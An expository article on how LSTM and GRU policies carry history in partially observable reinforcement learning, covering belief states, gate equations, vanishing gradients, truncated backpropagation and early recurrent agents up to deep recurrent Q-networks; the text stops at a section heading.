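# Recurrent networks in reinforcement learning: how LSTM policies use history, and how they fail

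## Why an agent needs its history, and how an LSTM can carry it

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. The simplest methods assume that each observation shows everything relevant to the next decision. In many real tasks it doesn't. A robot's camera may point only one way, or a sensor may report the angle of a joint but not how fast it turns. A common remedy is to put a recurrent network inside the policy. This neural network carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next, so that old observations can affect new actions. Researchers mostly use either the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber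 published in its best-known form in 1997, or a simpler variant, the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

A robot on a straight rail has to stop at a mark, and its sensor reports only its position. When it is 10 centimetres short of the mark, it should brake if it is moving quickly towards the mark and push forward if it is standing still. The reading is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current reading will treat them alike and get one wrong. An earlier reading lets the robot estimate its speed. If it was 14 centimetres short a tenth of a second ago, it is moving at about 40 centimetres per second. But if each reading can be off by one centimetre, that estimate can be off by 20 centimetres per second. The robot can make a better estimate from a longer run of readings and the motor commands it issued between them.

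### History and belief

Researchers model such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The definition here follows, with small changes of notation, the one that Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov give in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022). The environment has a state $s_t$. After action $a_t$ it moves to a new state with probability $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, pays a reward $r_{t+1}$ and emits an observation $y_{t+1}$ with probability $O(y_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$. The agent never receives $s_t$ itself. On the rail, the state is position and speed, the observation is position, and speed is the unobserved state. (Ni and colleagues call that part the "hidden state", a term that in what follows means only the vector a recurrent network carries.) Everything the agent has to go on at step $t$ is its history,

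$$\tau_t=(y_0,a_0,r_1,y_1,\dots,a_{t-1},r_t,y_t),$$

and the most general policy is a distribution over actions given that history, $\pi(a_t\mid\tau_t)$. The value of a history is the reward that the agent can expect from then on, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes distant rewards count less:

$$V^\pi(\tau_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}\,\Big|\,\tau_t\Big].$$

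If the agent could see the state, the history would add nothing, because the future depends on the past only through $s_t$. Every fully observable task of this kind has an optimal policy that uses no memory. When the agent cannot see the state, an action's expected return is an average over the states the agent might be in, each weighted by its probability given the history. These probabilities, $b_t(s)=P(s_t=s\mid\tau_t)$, are called the belief. Two histories that end in the same observation can imply different beliefs, and then the best action and the value generally differ too.

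The history grows with every step. The belief stays the same size, and Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\;\propto\;O(y_{t+1}\mid s',a_t)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum pushes the old belief forward through the dynamics, and the factor in front raises the weight of states that make the new observation likely. (For an agent that sees its rewards, they count as part of the observation.)

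Updating the belief exactly takes a lot of computation and, worse, requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent does not have. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) consider any summary $z_t$ that the agent can compute recursively, $z_{t+1}=\phi(z_t,y_{t+1},a_t)$, and ask when it can replace the history without loss. This is possible if the summary and action together predict both the immediate reward and the next summary as well as the full history would. The best policy that uses only such a summary then does as well as the best policy that uses the full history. The belief meets both conditions, but some tasks allow a smaller summary. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a running estimate of the state is enough.

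A summary that fails the two conditions can still be useful. An agent with its full history gains nothing by randomising, but Sinha and Mahajan give examples in which an agent using such a summary does better with a randomised policy than with any deterministic one. A recurrent network is a summary in which $\phi$ is a neural network with adjustable weights, and it is not guaranteed to meet the two conditions.

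### A window or a running summary

The obvious alternative is to give the policy only the last $m$ observations, a fixed window that practitioners call frame stacking. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists windows, beliefs, recurrence and external memory as the main ways to handle partial observability, with recurrence the most popular. A window of two or three readings works well enough for the rail robot, but a fixed window does not in general satisfy Sinha and Mahajan's conditions, and it scales badly when the observation that matters lies far back. With four possible observations, there are about a million windows of length 10 and about a trillion of length 20.

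Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, compare the window with one of the simplest recurrent summaries, a running average $z_t=\lambda z_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)y_t$. This average is a fixed linear recurrence, and trainable linear recurrences later became rivals of the LSTM. One of their tasks is the T-maze, where the agent sees a signal in the first cell, walks down a corridor of length $k$, and must turn up or down at the end according to the signal. Their bound on the data required depends on the complexity of the set of functions the learner must choose among. With a window, which has to span the whole corridor, this complexity grows exponentially with $k$. With the running average and $\lambda=(k-1)/k$, it grows only polynomially. The gain depends on slow forgetting, and for $\lambda$ below one half the two kinds of memory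 are equivalent in their analysis.

For rational $\lambda$ and suitably coded observations, one can in principle reconstruct an entire finite history from the average $z_t$. But older observations affect $z_t$ less. Two histories that agree on their last $m$ observations give averages at most $\sqrt2\,\lambda^m$ apart, so a policy that must distinguish them needs a very steep function, which neural networks learn less easily.

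Eberhard and colleagues also trained agents in the T-maze with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using 50 runs per setting. One agent received the current observation plus the slow average, and the other received a stack of $k$ frames. In long corridors the agent with the average did better, because the stacked input makes the network very large. But the experimenters used the known corridor length to set both memories. In an unfamiliar task, the agent has to learn what to keep and for how long, which is the purpose of an LSTM's gates.

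### The equations

Let $x_t$ be the network's input at step $t$: the observation, often with the previous action and sometimes the previous reward. An LSTM carries two vectors, a memory cell $c_t$ and an output $h_t$, which together form its hidden state. In the version that Tallec and Ollivier use in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018), one step is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(b_f+U_f h_{t-1}+W_f x_t) &&\text{forget gate}\\
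i_t&=\sigma(b_i+U_i h_{t-1}+W_i x_t) &&\text{input gate}\\
o_t&=\sigma(b_o+U_o h_{t-1}+W_o x_t) &&\text{output gate}\\
\tilde c_t&=\tanh(b_c+U_c h_{t-1}+W_c x_t) &&\text{candidate}\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+\tilde c_t\odot i_t &&\text{memory cell}\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t) &&\text{output}
\end{aligned}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The forget gate sets what fraction of each cell entry is kept, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$. The next step's gates and the rest of the agent receive the cell's contents only through $h_t$. Each entry has its own gates, so one entry can hold the T-maze signal for the length of the corridor while another tracks the last few readings.

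The original LSTM had no forget gate, so its cell could only accumulate. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate in 1999 so that the network could reset itself. In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues tested eight variants, each with one component changed, in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None clearly beat the standard design, and the forget gate and the final tanh proved the most critical parts.

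The GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed in 2014, has no separate cell. With an update gate $u_t$ and a reset gate $q_t$, and with biases left out, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
u_t&=\sigma(W_u x_t+U_u h_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\sigma(W_q x_t+U_q h_{t-1}),\\
\tilde h_t&=\tanh\big(W x_t+U(q_t\odot h_{t-1})\big),\\
h_t&=(1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u_t\odot\tilde h_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate controls how much of the old vector goes into the candidate. The update gate controls both how much of the old vector is kept and how much of the candidate is written, so an entry that takes in more new content keeps less of the old. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, found that the LSTM and the GRU performed far better than a plain tanh network on raw speech and about as well on music. The researchers could not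 determine which of the two gated networks was better.

### From a late reward to an early observation

In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses the actions and the critic estimates the reward to come. In the recurrent version both read the hidden state where the theory has the history:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad V_\psi(h_t)\approx V^{\pi}(\tau_t).$$

When there are a few discrete actions, the actor turns $h_t$ into a probability for each. To control a motor, it typically outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution. Some algorithms use a critic $Q_\psi(h_t,a_t)$ that scores a particular action as well.

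Suppose the agent turns the right way at the end of the T-maze and collects its reward. That reward should change how the network treated the signal many steps earlier. A policy-gradient method moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t),$$

where the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went after action $a_t$ than the critic had estimated. The reward enters only through the number $A_t$. The link to the old observation is in the other factor, because $h_t$ depends on what the weights did at every earlier step. Backpropagation through time works out this dependence by unrolling the network into one layer per step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the result as a sum of products, which for the actor's recurrent weights becomes

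$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{k\le t}\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\;\frac{\partial^+h_k}{\partial\theta},\qquad
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}=\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}.$$

The last factor in the sum, marked with a plus, is the direct effect of the weights at step $k$ alone, and it depends on the observation $y_k$. So a successful turn at step $t$ can strengthen the storage of the signal from step $k$ only through the middle factor, a product of $t-k$ matrices. (For an LSTM, $h$ is the pair of cell and output.)

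The critic and the discounted sum handle a delay between action and reward, but not a delay between observation and action. In the T-maze, the reward comes one step after the action, and the whole difficulty comes from the matrix product, so a better estimate of future reward does not help.

### Why the gradient vanishes or explodes

Take a plain recurrent network, $h_t=\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b)$. One factor of the product is $\mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)\,W$. The diagonal entries never exceed 1, so this factor can stretch a vector by at most $\rho$, the largest singular value of $W$, and therefore

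$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\right\|\le\rho^{\,t-k}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the gradient vanishes exponentially, and at most 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps. The gradient can explode only if $\rho>1$. If it grows by 10% a step, it is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. However, $\rho>1$ does not guarantee growth, because saturated units (those with $h$ close to 1 or −1) reduce the factor that multiplies the gradient at each step.

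Pascanu and colleagues state the condition using the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their inequality requires the largest singular value. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) states it with the singular value. The two can differ a lot. For example, if both rows of $W$ are $(2,-2)$, its only eigenvalue is zero, but the gradient doubles with every step back when the inputs hold the first unit near zero and saturate the second.

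Pascanu and colleagues prevent exploding gradients with little computation by scaling the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold, a method called clipping. Scaling up a vanishing gradient doesn't solve the opposite problem. The gradient is a sum of terms from different time steps, and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so the recent terms still dominate the older ones.

A recurrent network can retain information even when its gradient vanishes. A single unit with $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1})$ settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on its starting sign, and holds that one bit indefinitely. At either resting point, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by about 0.17. After ten steps, less than a ten-millionth of the gradient remains, so gradient descent has almost no signal for learning when to store the bit.

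### The cell as a shortcut

The wish to cure this problem has driven most work on recurrent architectures since, by the account in *Recurrent neural networks* (2024). The LSTM's answer is that its cell update is a sum. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}=\mathrm{diag}(f_t)+\text{terms that pass through } h_{t-1}.$$

The direct path from one cell state to the next has no weight matrix and no tanh, so over many steps the gradient along it is multiplied only by the product of the forget gates. For a constant gate, the arithmetic is as follows.

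| Forget gate | Bias that gives this value at zero input | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 35% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The same product scales the cell's content as it is carried forward, so a gate of 0.99 also leaves 37% of the old content after 100 steps. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) uses the time to fall to this level, $1/e$, as the network's characteristic forgetting time, which is about $1/(1-f)$ steps for a gate value of $f$.

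The initial forget bias therefore matters a good deal. With a bias of zero, the forget gates start near 0.5, and only about a millionth of the gradient remains after twenty steps. Many practitioners start with a bias of 1 or 2, which gives gates of about 0.73 or 0.88. Tallec and Ollivier argue that this suits medium gaps but fails for long ones. They propose drawing each forget bias as the logarithm of a random number between 1 and $T_{\max}-1$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest expected gap, and giving the input gate the opposite bias, so that the cell entries start with a range of forgetting times. This initialization clearly beat the usual one on a task of copying symbols across 500 or 2,000 steps, but it brought little or no benefit on tasks with mostly short gaps. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews later analyses that support the view that the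 forget gate dominates the LSTM's time scale.

Error also returns through the three gates and the candidate, as the full backward pass written out by Greff and colleagues shows. Unlike the direct path, these routes contain weight matrices, so gradients along them can explode as in a plain network, and clipping remains useful.

### Truncation

Unrolling the network over a whole episode takes memory and time proportional to the episode's length. Most implementations therefore cut experience into sequences of $L$ steps, the context length, and don't pass gradients between sequences. In the earlier recurrent agents that Ni and colleagues tabulate, $L$ ranges from 1–5 steps in one agent to as many as 2,048 in another. Truncation also limits exploding gradients, because it leaves at most $L$ factors to multiply together. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015)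 presents it as a remedy for them.

Whether to keep the hidden state at a cut is a separate choice. Usually the program carries it over, as Tallec and Ollivier point out in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017), so an observation older than $L$ steps can still influence the current action. But the training signal does not cross the cut, so no update teaches the network to store something before the cut because it proved useful afterwards. Training on short gaps can still produce longer memories. If it pushes a forget gate to 0.99, then 37% of the content survives 100 steps, whatever $L$ was. If the program instead resets the hidden state to zero at every cut, the network never trains with information from before the cut. Agents that train from stored experience require a further choice about the starting hidden state, because one saved with a sequence may be stale, meaning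 it was computed with older weights.

Training on sequences of length $L$ also limits learning across gaps shorter than $L$. If the right action depends on an observation $d$ steps back, that observation is in the same sequence only for the last $L-d$ steps. With $L=64$ and $d=50$, this is 14 of the 64 steps.

Truncating backpropagation can even give the gradient the wrong sign. Tallec and Ollivier built a toy system in which a parameter first pushes the output up and later pushes it down more strongly, with all its effects arriving within 23 steps. Training diverged with cuts every 10 or 100 steps because the truncated gradient had the wrong sign, but it converged with cuts every 200 steps. Their method, which cuts at random points and reweights what remains so that the gradient is correct on average, converged in every run. It helped only slightly on a text-prediction task, lowering bits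 per character from 1.43 to 1.40.

*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) shows that the gradient bias from truncation shrinks geometrically with the truncation length, provided the gradient decays exponentially on average. This is reassuring when a network's gates are at 0.9 and the task needs no higher value. It is much less reassuring when the task needs gates of 0.999 and training has not yet found them, because the bias is then small only because the network's current memory is too short for the task.

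### What a network can represent and what training finds

Ni and colleagues call recurrent agents a general method partly because of two theoretical results. One is a universality theorem by Anton Schäfer and Hans-Georg Zimmermann, restated in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). According to the theorem, recurrent networks can approximate discrete-time dynamical systems arbitrarily well under weak assumptions. The belief update is such a system, so a large enough recurrent network can track the belief as closely as desired over a fixed number of steps, provided the update is continuous. The LSTM and the GRU also have this property because suitable gate settings turn them into plain recurrent networks, as Jiang, Li and colleagues note in *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023).

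Without a limit on the number of steps, the guarantee weakens because small errors in each update can build up. The proofs that Jiang and colleagues survey then require some form of fading memory, in which older inputs matter less and less. A T-maze with no bound on its corridor violates this condition because its first observation never stops mattering. The network may also need to be very large. For linear recurrent networks, if the influence of old inputs falls off only as a power of time with a small exponent $\omega$, the known construction needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-1/\omega}$ units to reach an error of $\epsilon$. For an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 units when $\omega=0.25$ and about ten billion when $\omega=0.1$. Jiang and colleagues call this the curse of memory, but note that it is not a proven lower bound and that a better construction might need fewer units.

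The other result is Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's proof that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, which has little bearing on practice. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, object that the proof requires unlimited precision and unlimited computing time after the input has ended. One such construction stores a whole stack of symbols in a single number, which can hold only about 15 symbols in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They also think training is unlikely ever to find such weights, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) repeats this judgement.

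An LSTM can count by holding its forget and input gates at 1 and adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A GRU cannot count without limit, because the entries of its state stay between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues trained small networks of both kinds to recognise strings made of a run of one letter followed by an equally long run of another, with runs of up to 100. The LSTM stayed accurate up to runs of 256, but the GRU began accepting wrong strings at runs of 39, well within its training range. Training had found the LSTM's counting mechanism only approximately. The gates never quite reached 1, and each step up differed a little from each step down, so the count drifted until the network gave wrong answers.

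Those networks had a correct label for every string. A reinforcement learning agent has only its rewards, and in the T-maze an agent that ignores the signal still turns the correct way half the time. The gradient formula shows why it may keep ignoring the signal. Each term is a product of three factors: how strongly the actor's choice depends on the hidden state, how well the hidden state has carried the signal, and how strongly the signal entered it. The gradient for storing the signal is therefore close to zero if the actor ignores the part of the hidden state that would hold it, and the actor can't learn to use the signal if the hidden state doesn't hold it. Random initial weights usually provide a little of both storage and use, but their combined effect shrinks as the corridor gets longer.

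## 1990 to 2010: the first recurrent agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber was training recurrent networks from rewards several years before the LSTM. One algorithm in his *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) uses a network whose units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. A linear critic network predicts the final reward from the states of all the units. When the prediction rises from one step to the next, the algorithm changes the weights to make that transition more likely. It doesn't propagate gradients back through time, so it needs little computation. The network learned to output the exclusive-or of its inputs after a delay of a few steps.

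Schmidhuber's other design has two recurrent networks, a controller that chooses the actions and a model that learns to predict the controller's next inputs. One of these inputs is a "pain" signal, which the controller should keep at zero. The agent cannot differentiate the environment, so it differentiates the model instead. The gradient of the predicted pain runs back through the model to the controller's earlier actions, and through the controller's recurrent connections to earlier observations.

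*Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1991) reports two tests of memory, run by the students Josef (Sepp) Hochreiter and Klaus Bergner. In one, a controller with three units had to act as a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit until an input changes it. It reached an acceptable solution within a million steps in 20 of 30 runs. The other was pole balancing, in which the controller had to keep a pole hinged on a cart upright by pushing the cart along a short track. It observed the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. Before training, the controller dropped the pole after about 25 steps. After a few hundred trials, it could keep the pole up for more than 1,000 steps, and for more than 3,000 from easy starting positions, but never indefinitely. Even these results required the exact equations of the cart and pole in place of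 a learned model. Schmidhuber also conceded that the approach was impractical when a long time passed between an action and its consequences.

### Recurrent Q-learning

Long-Ji Lin and Tom Mitchell studied recurrent Q-learning, a simpler arrangement with no model, in *Reinforcement learning with hidden states* (1993). In Q-learning, the agent estimates the discounted reward that will follow each available action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In recurrent Q-learning, a recurrent network produces these estimates, so they can depend on the history. Lin's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), compares this agent with two others. One applies Q-learning to a fixed window, and the other applies it to the hidden state of a recurrent model that predicts observations and rewards.

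Lin had not expected recurrent Q-learning to work, because the network's training targets come partly from its own estimates, which carry no information at first and keep changing. But it did well on a small task in which an agent that sees only the neighbouring cells walks along a line to collect two cups. Even when 15% of its actions failed at random, it found the optimal policy in every run, while the window agent found it in three of five. Adding two random, irrelevant bits to the observation hardly affected it. The agent with a model did worse with these bits, because training the model to predict them kept changing its hidden state, which disrupted the Q-estimates that depended on that state. The problem went away when Lin froze the model.

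The simplest training target is the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If a good state and a bad state look alike, the network gives both the same middling value until its memory can tell them apart, and the error carries back into the value estimates of every earlier state. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much the target also uses the rewards the agent received later. When $\lambda=0$, the target uses none of them. All three agents learned much better with $\lambda=0.8$ than with $\lambda=0$.

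On pole balancing without velocities, Lin required each agent to balance the pole for 5,000 steps from each of seven starting angles. Averaged over the best five of six runs, the window agent needed 206 trials, the agent with a model 247 and recurrent Q-learning 552. The window agent did best because one earlier reading is enough, as it was for the robot on the rail. The cup task does not require much more history. An agent with a window of two past steps sometimes solved it by inferring its direction from its last moves, but when Lin forced it to walk the other way for a few steps, it kept going in the wrong direction.

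Lin doubted that any of the three designs would scale to much longer memories. The recurrent ones used variants of the Elman network, a plain recurrent network that feeds its hidden units back as inputs. Gradients in such networks tend to vanish. Lin also deliberately multiplied the error by 0.9 for each step back in time, and got better results. Over 50 steps, that factor alone leaves 0.5% of the signal. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum objected that recurrent Q-learning and similar methods needed a very large number of training steps.

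### Bakker's T-maze

Bram Bakker replaced the plain network with an LSTM in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), which is also the source of the T-maze in the previous section. The agent observes three bits. In the first cell they are 011 or 110, depending on where the goal is. They are 101 in the rest of the corridor and 010 at the junction. The agent can move north, east, south or west. It receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn at the junction and −0.1 for the wrong turn or for standing still.

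The network, with three memory cells and 12 ordinary hidden units, outputs one value per action. Bakker trained these values with Advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning. For a history $\tau_t$, its error is

$$\delta_t=V(\tau_t)+\frac{r_{t+1}+\gamma V(\tau_{t+1})-V(\tau_t)}{\kappa}-A(\tau_t,a_t),\qquad V(\tau_t)=\max_a A(\tau_t,a).$$

This $A$ is a rescaled Q-value, not the advantage $A_t$ of the policy-gradient formula. With $\kappa=1$ the rule is ordinary Q-learning. A smaller $\kappa$ widens the gap between the best action and the others by a factor of $1/\kappa$. Bakker used $\gamma=0.98$ in the T-maze, so a step backwards in the corridor, which makes the route two steps longer, lowers the expected return by only about 4%. The errors of a half-trained network easily hide a difference that small. Bakker set $\kappa=0.1$, which increases the difference to about 40%.

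Bakker updated the weights at every step, carrying the gradients forward, instead of cutting experience into sequences. The algorithm indefinitely keeps the part of the gradient that runs through the memory cells and follows every other path only one step back.

Besides memory, the agent needs to produce experience from which it can learn what to remember. An agent that moves at random in a corridor of length 50 takes 5,100 steps on average to reach the junction. At first, the gap between the signal and the turn is therefore about a hundred times longer than necessary, and it differs in every episode. Once the agent walks straight to the junction, the gap shrinks to 50 steps and the histories become nearly identical except for the signal. The agent must still try both turns at the junction, so it needs a lot of exploration there but little in the corridor.

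Bakker arranged this with a second, memoryless network that learns where the value estimates are poor. For an observation $y_t$, its training target is

$$|\delta_t|+\beta\,u(y_{t+1}),$$

where $u$ is the network's own output and $\beta$ is a discount factor. The output is therefore high for observations that come with large errors or soon lead to them. After linear scaling it serves as the temperature of the action choice, and a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Bakker calls this mechanism crucial in the T-maze, but reports no runs without it, so its share in the success is unknown.

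Two other agents used the same learning rule and the same exploration. One had an Elman network in place of the LSTM. The other followed *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) and had a table of values and one external memory bit that its actions could switch on and off. Bakker counted a run as successful if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time while still exploring, which in practice meant always turning correctly once exploration stopped. The LSTM succeeded in all ten runs at every tested length up to 50, and then less and less often up to 70, the longest corridor. The Elman network began to fail beyond length 10. The agent with the memory bit did worst. Bakker suggests this was probably because it had no gradient linking the reward to earlier events. In a second version, random numbers replaced the two outer bits of every corridor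 observation. This barely affected either recurrent network, and the LSTM kept its lead.

In Bakker's version of pole balancing, velocities are hidden and the two actions swap meanings in half the episodes. The agent sees which case applies only during the first 50 steps and must remember it afterward. In ten runs, the Elman network never learned to balance the pole for longer than those 50 steps. The LSTM learned to balance it indefinitely in both cases in two of ten runs, after an average of 6.25 million steps. In the other eight, it balanced the pole for hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with perfect control in one case and good control in the other, so it clearly remembered which case applied. This task needed no special exploration because even poor policies encounter many different failures.

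### Recurrent Policy Gradients

Bakker's agent has to estimate values, and in the T-maze these are harder to represent than the policy. The best move is east in every corridor cell, but the value rises with each step towards the junction. Since the cells look identical, a network has to count its steps to estimate the values accurately. In *Recurrent policy gradients* (2010), Wierstra, Förster and colleagues trained the policy directly.

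Let $H$ be a complete episode, including the unobserved states, and $R(H)$ its total reward. The expected reward is $J=\int p_\theta(H)R(H)\,dH$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(H)\,R(H)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. An action cannot affect earlier rewards either, so only the return $R_t$ from step $t$ onwards has to multiply the term for $a_t$. Averaging over $M$ episodes gives the estimator

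$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^n\mid\tau_t^n)\,\big(R_t^n-b\big).$$

The gradient estimate doesn't require the agent to see the state. The baseline $b$ reduces the noise in the estimate, which otherwise grows with the length of the episode. It introduces no bias, because the action probabilities sum to one and the gradient of that sum is zero. This is also true of a baseline that depends on the history, so a second LSTM can compute one. Wierstra and colleagues trained theirs on the returns the agent received rather than on bootstrapped targets, which can be badly wrong under partial observability. Their earlier paper, *Solving Deep Memory POMDPs with Recurrent Policy Gradients*, mentions another way to reduce the noise, a smaller discount factor, but this biases the gradient.

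To compute the estimate, the algorithm first runs the LSTM through a whole episode. It then goes backwards from the last step, accumulating a vector

$$g_t=(R_t-b)\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\partial h_t}+\Big(\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\Big)^{\!\top}g_{t+1}.$$

The first term is the return-weighted signal from the current action, and the second carries back the signals from all later actions. This is ordinary backpropagation through time, with the return-weighted signal replacing the prediction error used in supervised learning. Suppose the agent at the junction gives each turn a probability of one half and has a baseline of 1.95, the average of the two outcomes. A correct turn has a return 2.05 above the baseline. The output for that turn receives a signal of about +1 and the output for the other turn about −1, and both signals travel back along the memory cells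 to the first observation.

With ten memory cells and batches of 20 episodes, this method solved the T-maze up to length 90 and began to fail at 100. For corridors longer than 40, it needed less than a tenth of the iterations Bakker had reported. But Wierstra and colleagues took Bakker's numbers from the earlier publication, and the two agents also differed in network size, observations and exploration, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from learning a policy instead of values.

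For pole balancing, Wierstra and colleagues counted the trials until the agent first kept everything upright for more than 10,000 steps. The averages and standard deviations over 20 runs were as follows.

| Task | Velocities visible | Velocities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One pole | 863 ± 213 | 1,893 ± 527 |
| Two poles of different lengths | 4,981 ± 1,386 | 5,649 ± 1,548 |

Hiding the velocities more than doubled the training time for one pole, but for two poles the increase was small compared with the spread between runs.

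Wierstra and colleagues claim in their introduction that their method balances a single pole without observing velocities for over 100,000 steps, while earlier policy-gradient methods with memory could not get beyond 1,000. The experiments they describe support only 10,000 steps, which was their criterion for success. The figure of 1,000 comes from finite-state controllers, which move at random between a fixed set of memory states, with learned probabilities. One of these still failed after 500,000 trials. Wierstra and colleagues suspect that learning these random transitions together with the policy is too demanding. An LSTM policy updates its memory deterministically and randomizes only its actions. Earlier recurrent agents had already passed 1,000 steps. Lin's exceeded 5,000 in 1993, and two of Bakker's balanced the pole indefinitely.

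Two harder tasks gave more modest results. One was a maze with 89 states, unreliable movements and wall sensors that each gave a wrong reading 10% of the time. Bakker's earlier LSTM agent, from *The State of Mind* (2004), reached the goal in 93.9% of trials with a median of 61 steps, and the policy-gradient agent reached it in 95% with a median of 58. People always reached it, in 29 steps. The other task was a car-racing simulator, where the policy-gradient agent learned to steer and stay on the road within two minutes of driving, while a preset program slowly raised the speed. The agent lost control above 70 kilometres per hour in all ten runs, and its best lap took twice as long as a trained person's.

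By 2010, two different training methods had produced LSTMs that learned from rewards alone to retain a signal for 50 steps or more. But the networks and their inputs were small. Wierstra and colleagues used ten memory cells, and the largest observation in any of these experiments was 14 numbers. It came from Lin's simulated robot, which had to find its battery charger. No agent learned from camera images. Some of the pole-balancing tasks hid the velocities, but none hid the positions.

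The LSTM agents also wasted experience by not reusing it. Bakker's agent learned from each step as it happened, and the policy-gradient estimator is correct only for episodes generated by the current policy. Lin had reused old experience with recurrent Q-learning, but replayed whole trials from the first step, with the hidden state reset to zero. This recomputed every hidden state with the current weights, so none was out of date. Replaying whole trials is practical in the cup task, where a trial lasts at most 30 steps, but much less so when an episode lasts thousands of steps.

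## 2015 to 2019: LSTM actors and critics in deep reinforcement learning

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published the best-known version of the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari games from the image on the screen. DQN is Q-learning with a large network. Its convolutional layers detect the same small patterns everywhere in the image, and two fully connected layers turn the result into one value per action. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It computes the training targets with a second copy of the network, the target network, which it refreshes only every 10,000 updates so that the targets don't shift at every step. DQN has no memory, so its input includes the last four screens, because a single screen of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

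Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, replaced the first fully connected layer of a deep Q-network with an LSTM of the same size and gave the network one screen at a time. This deep recurrent Q-network has to compute a ball's speed from successive screens, using its hidden state. Inserting the LSTM between the two fully connected layers instead worked less well, perhaps because the LSTM did not receive the convolutional features directly.

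An LSTM needs sequences, so the agent can't train on single steps drawn at random. Hausknecht and Stone tried two ways of sampling. One replays a stored episode from its first step and carries the hidden state along, but neighbouring steps resemble each other, which is what random sampling is meant to avoid. The other starts at a random point in an episode, sets the hidden state to zero and runs for a fixed number of steps. Both worked about equally well on a set of games, and they used the second with a context length of ten. (R2D2, a later Atari agent, took up the question of the starting hidden state in 2018.)

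### Stacked screens or an LSTM

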